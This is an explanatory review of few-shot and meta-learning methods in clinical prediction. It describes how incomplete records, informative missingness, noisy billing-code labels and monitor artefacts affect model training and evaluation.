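# Learning from few cases in clinical machine learning: flawed health data, rare conditions and what meta-learning offers

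## What does the case for meta-learning in medicine claim?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Medical researchers are interested in it because they often have too few examples for clinical prediction. A model that estimates whether a patient has a disease, or will return to hospital within a month, normally needs data on hundreds or thousands of past patients with known outcomes, and for many diseases no hospital has that many. Researchers have tried meta-learning on health records, scans, heart and brain recordings, and blood tests. Some also recommend it because health data are of poor quality, which is a separate reason but easy to confuse with the shortage of examples.

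Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients with a rare inflammation of the blood vessels will lose kidney function within a year. It has records of twelve such patients, five of whom lost kidney function. In supervised learning, the standard technique, a computer adjusts a model until its outputs match the known answers for past patients. These answers are called labels, and here each one is "lost kidney function" or "did not". Twelve labels are too few because irrelevant facts can match all of them by chance. Imagine that each record holds 10,000 yes-or-no facts that have nothing to do with the kidneys and are as random as coin tosses. Each fact has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching all twelve labels, so on average two or three will look like perfect predictors, whereas with a thousand patients none would.

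Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, describe a real search under similar conditions at a hospital in Oregon. The disease was acute hepatic porphyria, a metabolic disorder that causes attacks of abdominal pain and nerve damage and often goes undiagnosed for years. The 205,571 patient records included 30 confirmed cases. The researchers trained a model to distinguish those 30 from everyone else, read the records of the 100 undiagnosed patients it ranked highest, and found 22 with fitting symptoms and no other explanation. Seven of the 22 took a urine test, and none had the disease. Seven tests are too few to show that the model failed, since porphyria is so rare that even a good search could easily find no cases.

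That search used electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files of diagnoses, tests, drugs, visits and notes that hospitals keep for care and billing. Other models use images, such as chest X-rays that a radiologist has marked as showing pneumonia or not. Still others use continuous monitoring data, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with each stretch of abnormal rhythm labeled.

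In this literature, a task is one prediction problem with its own labels. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023), a public test set of Stanford patient records, defines fifteen tasks, including predicting readmission within 30 days, an abnormal potassium result and a first diagnosis of lupus in the coming year. Researchers can also treat each hospital or each patient's heart rhythm as a task.

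A shot is a labelled example, and "few-shot" means having only a few for each class, or possible answer. Papers count shots differently, which matters when comparing their scores. Wornow and colleagues use "4-shot" to mean four positive and four negative examples for training, plus four more of each for choosing the model's settings, for a total of sixteen labels. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) use it to mean two cases and two controls (people without the disease) in *ProMeta*, a meta-learning system that diagnoses disease from proteins in the blood.

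A close alternative to meta-learning is pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a model is first trained on a large general dataset and then adjusted on the small target dataset. Wornow and colleagues pretrained a model on the histories of 2.57 million Stanford patients by having it predict the next diagnosis, drug or test code in each history, which needs no manual labelling. For each task, they then fitted a small classifier to the model's output using the few labelled examples, leaving the large model unchanged. Fine-tuning often adjusts the large model too. Meta-learning also draws on other patients' data, but it trains on many simulated small problems and aims to find the starting point that performs best after a brief adaptation to each one.

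### How to read the scores

Most of the experiments report one or more of the same few measures, and a condition's rarity affects some of these far more than others. Prevalence is the share of people in a group who have the condition. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have it, and it depends heavily on prevalence. For example, a model might flag 90% of people who have a disease and 5% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where one patient in five has the disease, it would flag 180 patients correctly and 40 wrongly out of every 1,000, a PPV of 82%. If the same model screened 100,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease, it would flag 90 correctly and 4,995 wrongly, a PPV below 2%.

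AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on prevalence in this way. It is the probability that the model gives a random case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, which means that it ranks a random woman with a malignant tumour above a random woman with a benign one about nine times in ten. AUROC measures only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery. Calibration is a separate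 property that measures whether the predicted risks agree with the actual rates.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average PPV as the model finds more of the cases. Its chance level equals the prevalence, so a score that would be poor for ovarian tumours in that group, where 49% were malignant, can be good for porphyria. Hersh and colleagues estimated their model's average precision, a measure closely related to AUPRC, at only 6%, but random picking would have given 0.015%.

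Specialists disagree about how much weight AUPRC deserves. *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) recommends it when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it has no clear interpretation and leaves out true negatives, the healthy people a model correctly does not flag. They prefer AUROC with a calibration plot and a measure of whether decisions improve. Their concern that AUPRC depends on prevalence matters in practice, at least for comparing papers. Li and colleagues tested on groups in which about a quarter of the people had the disease, so a model guessing at random would score an AUPRC of about 0.25. Their AUPRC values would not carry over to a clinic where one visitor in a thousand has the disease.

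### The argument and where it slips

In *Meta-learning in healthcare* (2023), which they call the first comprehensive survey of the subject, Rafiei, Moore and colleagues argue that meta-learning is an appealing solution for health data. They describe these data as "typically incomplete, deficient, noisy, and biased" and say that finding the right pattern in them is the main challenge for automated systems. Meta-learning suits such data, they argue, because it performs well with limited data, draws on earlier experience and copes with domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. They add that ordinary machine learning needs large volumes of data, while meta-learning can learn from a small number of examples "and still deliver reliable results".

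The case for meta-learning in medicine combines three claims, that it copes with few labels, with differences between hospitals and between patients, and with defective data. The first is the most common in the wider literature. *A Comparative Evaluation of Meta-Learning Models* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, relies on it almost entirely, arguing that a model should learn how to learn because labels take time and expertise to produce and rare diseases provide few of them.

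The survey's reasoning slips in the third claim, which starts from a premise about the quality of data but credits meta-learning with an ability that concerns quantity. One could read "incomplete" or "deficient" as "too few patients", but the sources that Rafiei and colleagues cite for the sentence do not suggest that reading. One is a general review of big data in healthcare. The other, by Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, concerns "large, sometimes highly heterogeneous" sources of clinical data. The survey makes the same step in its discussion of risk prediction, where a passage on scarce, costly, noisy and irregular records ends with a call for models that work with limited data, with no mention of noise.

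Poor data quality and small numbers of cases can occur separately. A hospital with 200,000 half-filled records has a quality problem but enough cases of common outcomes. A registry of twelve patients whose diagnoses a specialist has confirmed has reliable labels but a severe shortage of cases. Researchers using the hospital's records need to work out why entries are missing and which ones are wrong. Those using the registry need to borrow information from other patients, which is what meta-learning does.

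If anything, defects in the data do more harm when there are few cases. *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (Liang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2022) observes that few-shot methods "typically assume clean support sets". The support set is the handful of labelled examples that a method uses to adapt to a new task. One popular method averages the examples of each class and assigns a new patient to the class with the nearer average. If it has only two examples labelled as cases and one is wrong, the "case" average lands about halfway between the sick and the healthy. One wrong label among a thousand would barely move the average. Even if each label has only a 10% chance of being wrong, a set of four contains at least one error about a third of the time.

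The claim about defective data could still be true. A model that trains on many flawed tasks might learn which signals remain reliable despite the flaws, and Rafiei and colleagues list a study of skin cancer detection that adapts a meta-learned model to noisy data. But success with few labels does not show that meta-learning can handle defective data, which has to be argued and tested separately.

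### What would count as evidence

A fair test of learning from few labels must use diseases absent from the training tasks and patients who are also new. Simpler methods, the baselines, must get the same few labels. Li and colleagues' design comes close to this. They held back 91 diseases that people already had when they gave blood and 122 that appeared later, kept the people in the test separate from those in training, and ran eight baselines on identical splits, five times. They also dropped any training disease whose patients overlapped with those of a test disease by more than 75%, which still allows fairly similar diseases in training. A disease unlike any in the training data would be a harder test.

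The shortage of cases in such experiments is also artificial. Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of their 53,014 participants for testing, and every test disease had more than 50 cases in that group, or roughly 1% of it or more. By comparison, porphyria with symptoms affects about one person in 100,000. Simulating scarcity is hard to avoid because a truly rare disease leaves too few patients to test on. The Stanford test set, for example, has 13 people with a new diagnosis of celiac disease, and Wornow and colleagues concede that scores based on so few patients are unstable. Simulated scarcity is still much better than no comparison. Rafiei and colleagues report that the studies of records and physiological signals in their survey often did not compare their models with any others, and they call the field's evaluation protocols "limited, overly simplified, or unrealistic".

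Claims about differences between hospitals can be tested only by external validation, which Van Calster and colleagues define as testing a model on people from another place, period or setting. Internal validation uses people from the population that supplied the training data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, also discuss a hybrid, internal-external validation, in which researchers with data from several hospitals leave out each one in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out. The Stanford model had not been tested at other hospitals when Wornow and colleagues released it. They expected it to lose some accuracy elsewhere but could not say how much.

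Meta-learning usually adapts to a new hospital using some labelled patients from that hospital. An ordinary model should also be refitted on those patients, or nobody can tell whether the gain came from meta-learning or from having local data. A heart monitor that adapts to one person has to be tested on people who were not in the training data, because two stretches of one patient's ECG are far more alike than stretches from different patients. The hospitals or patients in the test should also differ substantially from those in training. Rafiei and colleagues note that meta-learning commonly assumes a single learning strategy will suit every task, and that this often fails in practice.

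Testing how well meta-learning handles defective data requires an experiment in which the defects are known. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) provides an example. It compares meta-learning with ordinary training on all classes at once as the share of wrong labels rises from 0 to 15% to 30%, and meta-learning holds up better. However, it uses standard image benchmarks rather than patient data, and wrong labels are only one of the defects the survey lists. A clinical version would also have to remove test results selectively, to reflect how clinicians decide what to measure, and keep the number of patients fixed to separate the effect of bad data from that of little data. Experiments on few labels often clean the data first. Li and colleagues removed entries with missing values, which is reasonable for their purpose but means that their results cannot show how well their method handles missing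 data.

Bias and systematic error are harder still, because the test labels may contain the same errors. In the Oregon records, 47 patients had the diagnostic code for acute porphyria, but Hersh and colleagues confirmed only 30 of them when they read the files. If they had trained and tested a model on the codes, identifying the other 17 as porphyria cases would have counted as correct.

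## Why are clinical records and monitoring streams incomplete and noisy?

The seventeen wrong porphyria codes in Oregon were ordinary errors. Hospital staff keep records to treat patients and bill for the treatment, and bedside monitors are there to alert nurses. Researchers use the data from both later, when some of what they need is missing and some of the rest is wrong.

### From the bedside to the dataset

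Suppose a 62-year-old woman comes to a city hospital short of breath, and researchers later use her record to train a model that predicts death within a year. Four years earlier, a hospital in another town treated her for a heart attack. The city hospital's files won't show it unless she mentions it and somebody types it in. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, describe this as a hazard of research on any single hospital's records, which can lack critical events because people get care in several places. In the dataset she looks like someone who never had a heart attack, because an unrecorded diagnosis and a disease the patient does not have both appear as the absence of a code.

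On the ward, her doctor orders only the tests that seem useful. A nurse takes her pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level every few hours, so changes between checks go unrecorded. Routine checks can miss a lot. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital wards, cites a study of patients recovering from abdominal surgery. Continuous monitoring found oxygen saturation below 92% in 98% of them, while routine rounds found it in 16%. About half had spells below 85% that lasted more than ten minutes.

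A bedside monitor would fill in the hours missing from a patient's chart, but a sensor may come off when the patient turns over, and somebody has to type the patient's record number into the machine. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues collected a month of monitor data from five intensive care units in San Francisco. They found in a pilot phase that the typed numbers were unreliable, so they used the hospital's log of bed transfers to match the data to patients.

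Cleaning laboratory data can erase the reason a result is missing. *Generalizable EHR-R-REDCap pipeline for a national multi-institutional rare tumor patient registry* describes the extraction of more than 500,000 laboratory values for 1,109 patients, for a registry of Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. The researchers had to sort the tests into common categories and remove entries such as "refused" and "canceled", which their database could not import. After this cleaning, a test that a patient refused looks the same as one that nobody ordered.

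After a patient's hospital stay, a clerk or doctor translates it into billing codes. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data* that the date on a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, which may be years after the disease began, and that the choice of code may depend more on reimbursement rules than on the reason for the visit. They cite a study of general practices in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. In training data that spans such a change, the increase would look like a rise in depression itself.

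If a patient dies at home, the hospital may never hear of it. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared deaths in a health-record database of advanced lung cancer patients with a more reliable source. Among patients whose deaths the database had missed, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of the true date of death and 74% within four months. They had stopped coming because they were dying, so an analysis that treats them as alive when last seen overestimates survival. For patients whose first treatment included platinum drugs, the error in median survival was about half a month. It grew to 3.3 months in a simulation in which the records captured only 63.4% of deaths.

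Researchers may lose more data by excluding patients whose records are incomplete. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of this on 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and whose general health had been graded by anaesthetists. Patients in grade 4, who have severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest grade, and nearly seven times as many with drug orders. Requiring complete records therefore selects sicker patients and leaves few healthy people in a model's training data.

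### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by how the cause of the gap relates to the missing value. The scheme goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, and the names of its categories are easy to misunderstand.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap is the same for every patient. If a technician drops a rack of blood tubes, the patients who lose their results are a random sample of those tested that morning. The researcher has fewer results, but the remaining ones are still representative.

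Data are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on information in the record. For example, a clinic might have 500 older and 500 younger patients, with high cholesterol in 60% of the older group and 20% of the younger, or 40% overall. Doctors test 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger, choosing whom to test within each age group without regard to cholesterol. Of the 500 people tested, 260 (52%) have high cholesterol. This figure is too high, but because everyone's age is recorded, a researcher can calculate the rate in each age group and average the two equally to recover the true 40%.

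Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even among patients who look alike in the rest of the record. *Diagnosis, testing, treatment, and outcomes among patients*, a study of lung cancer care in the United States, describes a likely example, in which tests for tumour mutations may go unrecorded, especially when the result is negative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have a mutation, and the records include every positive result but only half of the 800 negative ones. The mutation then appears in 200 of 600 recorded results, or 33%, although the true rate is 20%. If nothing else in the record distinguishes the patients with missing results, reweighting the recorded results will not correct this error.

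In symbols, let M mean that a value is missing, X the value and R the rest of the record. Under the first kind, P(M | X, R) = P(M). Under the second, P(M | X, R) = P(M | R). Under the third, M still depends on X after R is taken into account. Researchers cannot tell the second kind from the third using the recorded data alone, because the comparison needs the missing values. They have to look elsewhere, as the lung cancer researchers did to find the deaths, or ask the people who fill in the records. Sometimes a fuller record solves the problem. If doctors wrote down how worried they were each time they ordered a test, a gap that now depends on unrecorded illness would depend on something in the record.

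Missingness is informative when a gap helps to predict the label. In the cholesterol clinic, an empty field would be a fairly good sign that the patient was young, and so less likely to die soon, even though the data are missing at random.

### What the timing of a blood test reveals

The largest test of informative missingness is by Agniel and colleagues. They took all 669,452 patients aged 89 or younger who had visited either of two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006, and checked whether their records showed them alive three years after that year ended. For each patient and each of 272 common laboratory tests, they picked one result at random from the year and looked up the previous result for that test, if there was one.

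The first analysis ignored the test results. For 233 of the 272 tests, having had the test was associated with whether patients survived, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, it was associated with a higher chance of death. The other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests, were associated with a lower chance of death because doctors order them at routine check-ups for people who are well enough to attend.

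Next they compared two sets of facts about each test. One set held the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The other held the hour and weekday of the order and, where there were two tests, the time between them. They fitted models that predicted survival from age, sex and race plus one set, the other or both. Of the 210 tests with enough pairs to study, 174 improved predictions over age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those 174, or 68%, timing predicted survival better than the result. For 127 of the 210, a model with both sets predicted survival best.

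The timing of a white blood cell test can be more closely linked to survival than its result. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, while the rate for patients tested at 4 pm was 93.0% if the count was low and 91.4% if it was high. The time between tests was even more strongly linked to survival. Among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count whose last test was at least a year earlier.

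The 68% figure depends on having two tests. With one test and one variable at a time, timing and test values were nearly even as predictors. The value or its flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or weekday for 118. A short interval between tests means that somebody wanted to check again, and the interval was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests in the paired analysis. It accounts for much of the advantage of timing there.

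It is less certain what the 4 am test measures. Agniel and colleagues suggest that doctors see only sick patients in the middle of the night. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, offers another explanation for part of the pattern, which is that hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. On that account, the hour mainly identifies people who are staying in hospital, whether or not anybody was worried about them that night. Agniel and colleagues checked this and found that separating inpatients from others explained some of the link with survival but not all of it. The review also describes a case in which such a pattern misled researchers. They attributed a 24-hour cycle in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work showed that it came at least partly from more frequent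 sampling of the sicker patients.

Both explanations raise the same difficulty for a prediction model, because the signal depends on how a hospital works. If the hospital moved its morning blood round from 4 am to 6 am, the model's risk estimates would change even though the patients were no healthier. Agniel and colleagues say that a survival model built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. Their study shows that a gap in the record, or a test at an odd hour, is informative. It does not show that timing would beat results in a full model, because they deliberately kept their models simple and left out diagnoses, drugs and smoking.

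### Filling the gaps, and what each method assumes

Most prediction models need a number in every field, so researchers fill the gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. The crudest kind, mean imputation, uses the average of the recorded values. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and a level below 2 is normal. Suppose doctors measure it only in the 100 sickest of 1,000 patients and find an average of 3. Mean imputation would give the other 900 a lactate of 3 as well, making fairly healthy people look ill, because the average comes only from the patients doctors chose to test.

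Researchers often fill gaps in repeated measurements by carrying the last value forward. This works well for something that changes slowly, such as weight, but badly when a patient who was stable at the last measurement has since deteriorated, which is when a prediction matters most.

Multiple imputation is more careful because it accounts for uncertainty about the missing values. The analyst models how the columns of the dataset relate to each other, uses that model to draw several plausible values for each gap, fits the prediction model to each completed copy of the data and combines the results. This gives sound results when data are missing at random and the model of the columns is good. It fails in the tumour example, where the 400 missing results are all negative. The analyst would fill them in from the recorded results, a third of which are positive, and so add about 133 mutations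 that do not exist. With few patients, there is also too little data to estimate the model of the columns reliably.

All these methods throw away the fact that the value was missing. A missingness indicator keeps it by adding a second column, with 1 where staff took a measurement and 0 where they did not. The model can then learn that an unordered lactate test is a good sign, but this makes it rely partly on the doctors' judgment. If it warns of death because a worried doctor has just ordered six tests, the doctor learns nothing new from the warning. If doctors begin to order tests because the model suggests them, the meaning of the column changes. Indicators also add inputs. With 99 variables, adding an indicator and the time since the last measurement for each one makes 297 inputs at every time step. In a study of twelve patients, the extra columns make it much more likely that an irrelevant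 one will match the labels by luck.

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, tried to build better assumptions into the model itself. A recurrent neural network reads a patient's measurements in time order and keeps a running summary, which it updates at each step. Their version, GRU-D, assumes that an old measurement loses its relevance, because the body tends to return to its usual state. When a value is missing, the network uses a mixture of the last measurement and the average:

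estimate = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average

The weight γ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as time passes, following γ = exp(−max(0, w·t + b)), where t is the time since the last measurement and the network learns w and b for each variable. For example, suppose a heart rate was last measured at 120, the average is 80, and the network has learned w = 0.1 per hour and b = 0. After seven hours γ is about 0.5 and the estimate is 100, and after a day γ is 0.09 and the estimate is about 84. GRU-D fades its running summary in a similar way and also takes the missingness indicators as input.

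GRU-D made modest gains in tests by Che and colleagues. They first used 19,714 admissions to a Boston hospital, 1,716 of which ended in death more than 48 hours after admission. Using the first 48 hours of data, GRU-D predicted these deaths with an AUROC of 0.853. The same kind of network reached 0.819 when they filled gaps with the mean and 0.838 when they added the indicators and time intervals as extra columns. A random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, scored 0.829 with or without indicators. On a smaller public set of intensive care records with 554 deaths, GRU-D scored 0.842, while the plain network scored 0.816 with the extra columns and 0.820 without them.

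They also ran an experiment that shows when indicators do harm. They took complete recordings of hand gestures and made four versions by deleting the same share of values from each, varying how closely the gaps were related to the correct answer. The network with indicators as extra columns did well when the gaps were informative and failed when they were not, apparently because it found meaningless patterns in the gaps. GRU-D did best in all four versions.

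That result is encouraging, but in each version the gaps followed the same rule in the training and test data. The rule would not hold at a new hospital with different habits, and a decay rate learned in Boston would reflect Boston's testing schedule. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare conditions. GRU-D performed best on the larger training sets, and even the smallest sample that Che and colleagues drew from the Boston data, 2,000 admissions, would have contained about 170 deaths.

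### Wrong labels

The gaps already described mostly affect a model's inputs, but they also cause some label noise, meaning errors in the answers the model learns from. The lung cancer database, for example, labelled people as alive when they had died. Agniel and colleagues faced the same problem because the two hospitals identified deaths mainly by matching names and other personal details against a government file, and mistakes in either source could prevent a correct match.

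Billing codes are the easiest diagnostic labels to get, since every hospital has them for every patient. Clinicians usually check them by chart review, reading the full file to decide whether the patient has the disease. In Oregon, chart review confirmed only 64% of the porphyria codes. Chart review is the better standard, but the clinician can only judge what the file contains, so it may miss the disease in a patient whose decisive test was done at another hospital.

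Experts also disagree, even in a study as unusually careful as that of Drew and colleagues. Four nurses with doctorates, who had all taken a ten-week course in reading ECGs, used a written protocol to judge whether heart-rhythm alarms were true or false. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. The nurses did much better than that, but they still disagreed on about one alarm in twenty.

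Reviewers agree less often when they have less evidence. In one of the studies in *From perception to response*, two reviewers used nurses' observations and patients' records to judge 94 alerts from wearable sensors. They called 33 true and 41 false, and could not decide on 20. Researchers often drop such cases before training or testing a model. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than use on a ward, where the model will have to handle doubtful cases too.

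Labels for medical images are often taken from the radiologist's written report. A program searches the text for a finding such as pneumonia and labels the X-ray accordingly. It has to recognise that "no evidence of pneumonia" is a negative, and it needs a rule for "pneumonia cannot be excluded", which is neither a yes nor a no. Findings that the report leaves out are even harder to handle. A radiologist asked to check the position of a feeding tube may not mention an old scar already known to the ward, and the program will label the image as free of scars. Even a program that reads every report perfectly can still copy the radiologist's mistakes into the labels, so its accuracy should be checked against the images as well as the text.

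Sometimes the definition of a condition is in dispute. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has had two main definitions in recent decades. The older one requires an infection and abnormal values for at least two of temperature, heart rate, breathing and white cell count. The newer one, published by an international panel in 2016, requires an infection and a measurable worsening of organ function. A man with pneumonia, a temperature of 38.5°C, a heart rate of 105 and healthy organs has sepsis only under the older definition. A woman with an infected wound and failing kidneys, but no fever or racing pulse, may meet only the newer one. Neither label is a recording error, but a model trained on one definition will look faulty when tested on the other. Both definitions also need measurements that staff may not have taken.

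Some of these errors behave like random noise. Others skew the data in one direction, which is worse because more data will not cancel them out. They can also affect some groups of patients more than others.

### How a good code gives bad labels

A code can look accurate by most standards and still be wrong in most of the patients who have it. Take a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000, and a billing code that marks 80% of those who have it and wrongly marks only 0.1% of everyone else. Among 200,000 patients:

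| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Not coded | 20 | 199,700 | 199,720 |
| Total | 100 | 199,900 | 200,000 |

Only 80 of the 280 coded patients have the condition, so the labels have a positive predictive value of about 29%. If one patient in ten had the condition, 99% of the coded patients would be true cases.

For the rare condition, the share of coded patients who are true cases depends almost entirely on the number of false positives. For that share to reach 90%, the code could wrongly mark only about nine people in 200,000, or one in 22,500. The Oregon porphyria code came fairly close, with 17 false positives among some 205,000 patients, about one in 12,000. Even so, more than a third of the patients with the code did not have porphyria, because the disease is much rarer than 1 in 2,000.

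Researchers can tighten the rule, for instance by requiring the code on two separate dates. If that cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% and the share of true cases found to 70%, 70 of the 90 coded patients, or 78%, would be true cases. The stricter rule would also miss ten more of every hundred true cases, probably the milder ones, because those patients visit less often.

Alternatively, someone can read all 280 files and keep the 80 true cases, which takes a few weeks and is usually worth doing for rare conditions. But the 20 patients the code missed stay in the comparison group, labelled as healthy. They are much harder to find, because a random sample of 1,000 uncoded files would contain, on average, only 0.1 missed cases. Validation studies can therefore measure what share of coded patients are true cases far more easily than what share of true cases the code finds.

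Wrong labels also distort evaluation. If a perfect model flagged exactly the 100 people with the condition and was scored against the codes, it would appear to have found 80 of 280 cases, a detection rate of 29%, and to have raised 20 false alarms. A model that reproduced the errors in the codes would score higher, even though it would be worse at identifying the condition.

### Artefacts and false alarms

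Monitoring streams have few of the gaps common in health records, but much of what they contain is not physiological. An ECG electrode picks up small voltages on the skin. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) explains that a detached sensor, a moving patient or electrical interference can produce a false signal, called an artefact, that closely resembles a dangerous rhythm. That rhythm is often ventricular tachycardia, a run of fast beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Manufacturers set monitors to be sensitive to it because a missed case may be fatal.

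Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose ECG seemed to show ventricular tachycardia in six of seven leads, each a different electrical view of the heart. The seventh lead, the blood pressure and the oxygen sensor all showed a normal heartbeat. The patient was probably brushing their teeth with their right hand. The monitor normally displayed only two leads, and the seventh was not one of them, so a nurse glancing at the screen would have seen what looked like an emergency. The movement also corrupted the breathing signal, and the monitor recorded 162 breaths a minute. A researcher who downloaded the data would find that number stored like any other measurement.

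Their study covered all 461 patients treated in the five units in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms that month, most of them silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The nurses judged all 12,671 alarms of six types that signal a disturbed heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The share of false alarms was 86.8% for ventricular tachycardia and 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of beating.

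One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, or 45%. This patient's heartbeat produced a weak electrical signal in the six limb leads, so the monitor kept missing beats and reporting that the heart had slowed or stopped, although the signal in the chest lead was strong enough to count the beats. The 88.8% figure therefore describes the alarms in those units better than it describes the typical patient, and a model trained on all 12,671 would be skewed toward this one patient.

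Other false alarms came from monitor settings rather than sensors. Staff had switched on pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, and without it the monitor can misclassify paced beats as a dangerous rhythm. True alarms were often of little use too. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each attack, only 12 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment.

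In 2015 PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, made false alarms the subject of its annual contest. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes how the organisers assembled 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organisers kept only those that a two-thirds majority agreed were true or agreed were false. Teams wrote programs to distinguish true alarms from false ones. The scoring penalised silencing a true alarm five times as heavily as accepting a false one.

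Of the 1,250 alarms, 801 (64%) were false. The share ranged from 6% for an extremely fast heart rate to 86% for asystole, in which the heart stops. On the contest's web page, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015), the organisers warn that these figures need not match the true rates in any hospital. They had allowed at most three alarms of each type per patient, a limit that would have excluded nearly all the alarms from Drew's patient with the weak signal.

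Among the 38 teams, the best at judging alarms as they sounded kept 92% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. On the 500 test alarms, that means silencing about a dozen of the 157 real emergencies. When programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm, the winner kept 99% of true alarms and rejected 80% of false ones, but a patient whose heart has stopped may not be able to wait that long.

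### False alarms in 2025 and 2026

A decade later the published rates are still high, though many of them rest on old data. In *Association of ventricular tachycardia burden with 30-day in-hospital mortality*, Vajta Gomez, Pelter and colleagues (2025) put the share of ventricular tachycardia alarms that are false at 80–90%, citing studies that include Drew's. Their own patients were in intensive care units at the same hospital as Drew's between 2013 and 2015. The most useful newer collection is VTaC, a public set of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three American hospitals, with each alarm reviewed by at least two experts. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, report that 71% of these alarms are false.

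For the same type of alarm, the share was 87% in Drew's units, 76% in the 2015 contest and 71% in VTaC. Drew and colleagues counted every alarm in a month, the contest capped the number from each patient, and all three used data from different hospitals and monitors, so the decline is not evidence of steady progress.

False-alarm rates differ even more between kinds of ward. In *Comparison of Postoperative Continuous Wireless Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring with Traditional Telemetry*, which followed 53 patients after heart surgery, the conventional system recorded 190 events, of which only 21 (11%) were false, mostly because of noise or a disconnected cable. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* compared standard monitoring with a patch stuck to the chest. Of the standard system's 20 high-priority alarms, 8 were false, against 1 of 365 for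 the patch. The patch's result is less impressive than it looks, because 361 of its alarms were for one condition, an extremely fast but otherwise normal heartbeat, and a few patients could have produced most of them. Among lower-priority alarms, 10% of the patch's were false, compared with 31% of the standard system's.

Most alarms come from problems with the signal rather than the patient's condition. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months of 2023. Of these, 85% were technical, meaning that the monitor could not read a signal, usually because of a presumed sensor fault such as a loose electrode. The study could not measure how many of the rest were false. In the ward study of wearable sensors, 878 of 972 alerts were technical. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter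 Defibrillators*, on vests that deliver a shock if the wearer's heart fails, found 3,019 false alarms, of which 2,917 came from artefacts.

Very short alarms are harder to classify. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a newborn unit in Kenya, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers plausibly take this as a sign that many were unwarranted, but a brief fall in oxygen can be real, and nobody had checked each alarm against the baby's condition.

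Software has become better at sorting true alarms from false. Syed and Yasaei built a system that keeps an alarm, silences it or refers it to a person. They capped the share of silenced alarms that could be genuine at 5%, and used a statistical test on labelled alarms to choose a setting that would stay within that cap with 95% confidence. On VTaC's official test set, the system silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. The set has only 137 genuine alarms, so 1.5% is about two alarms, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

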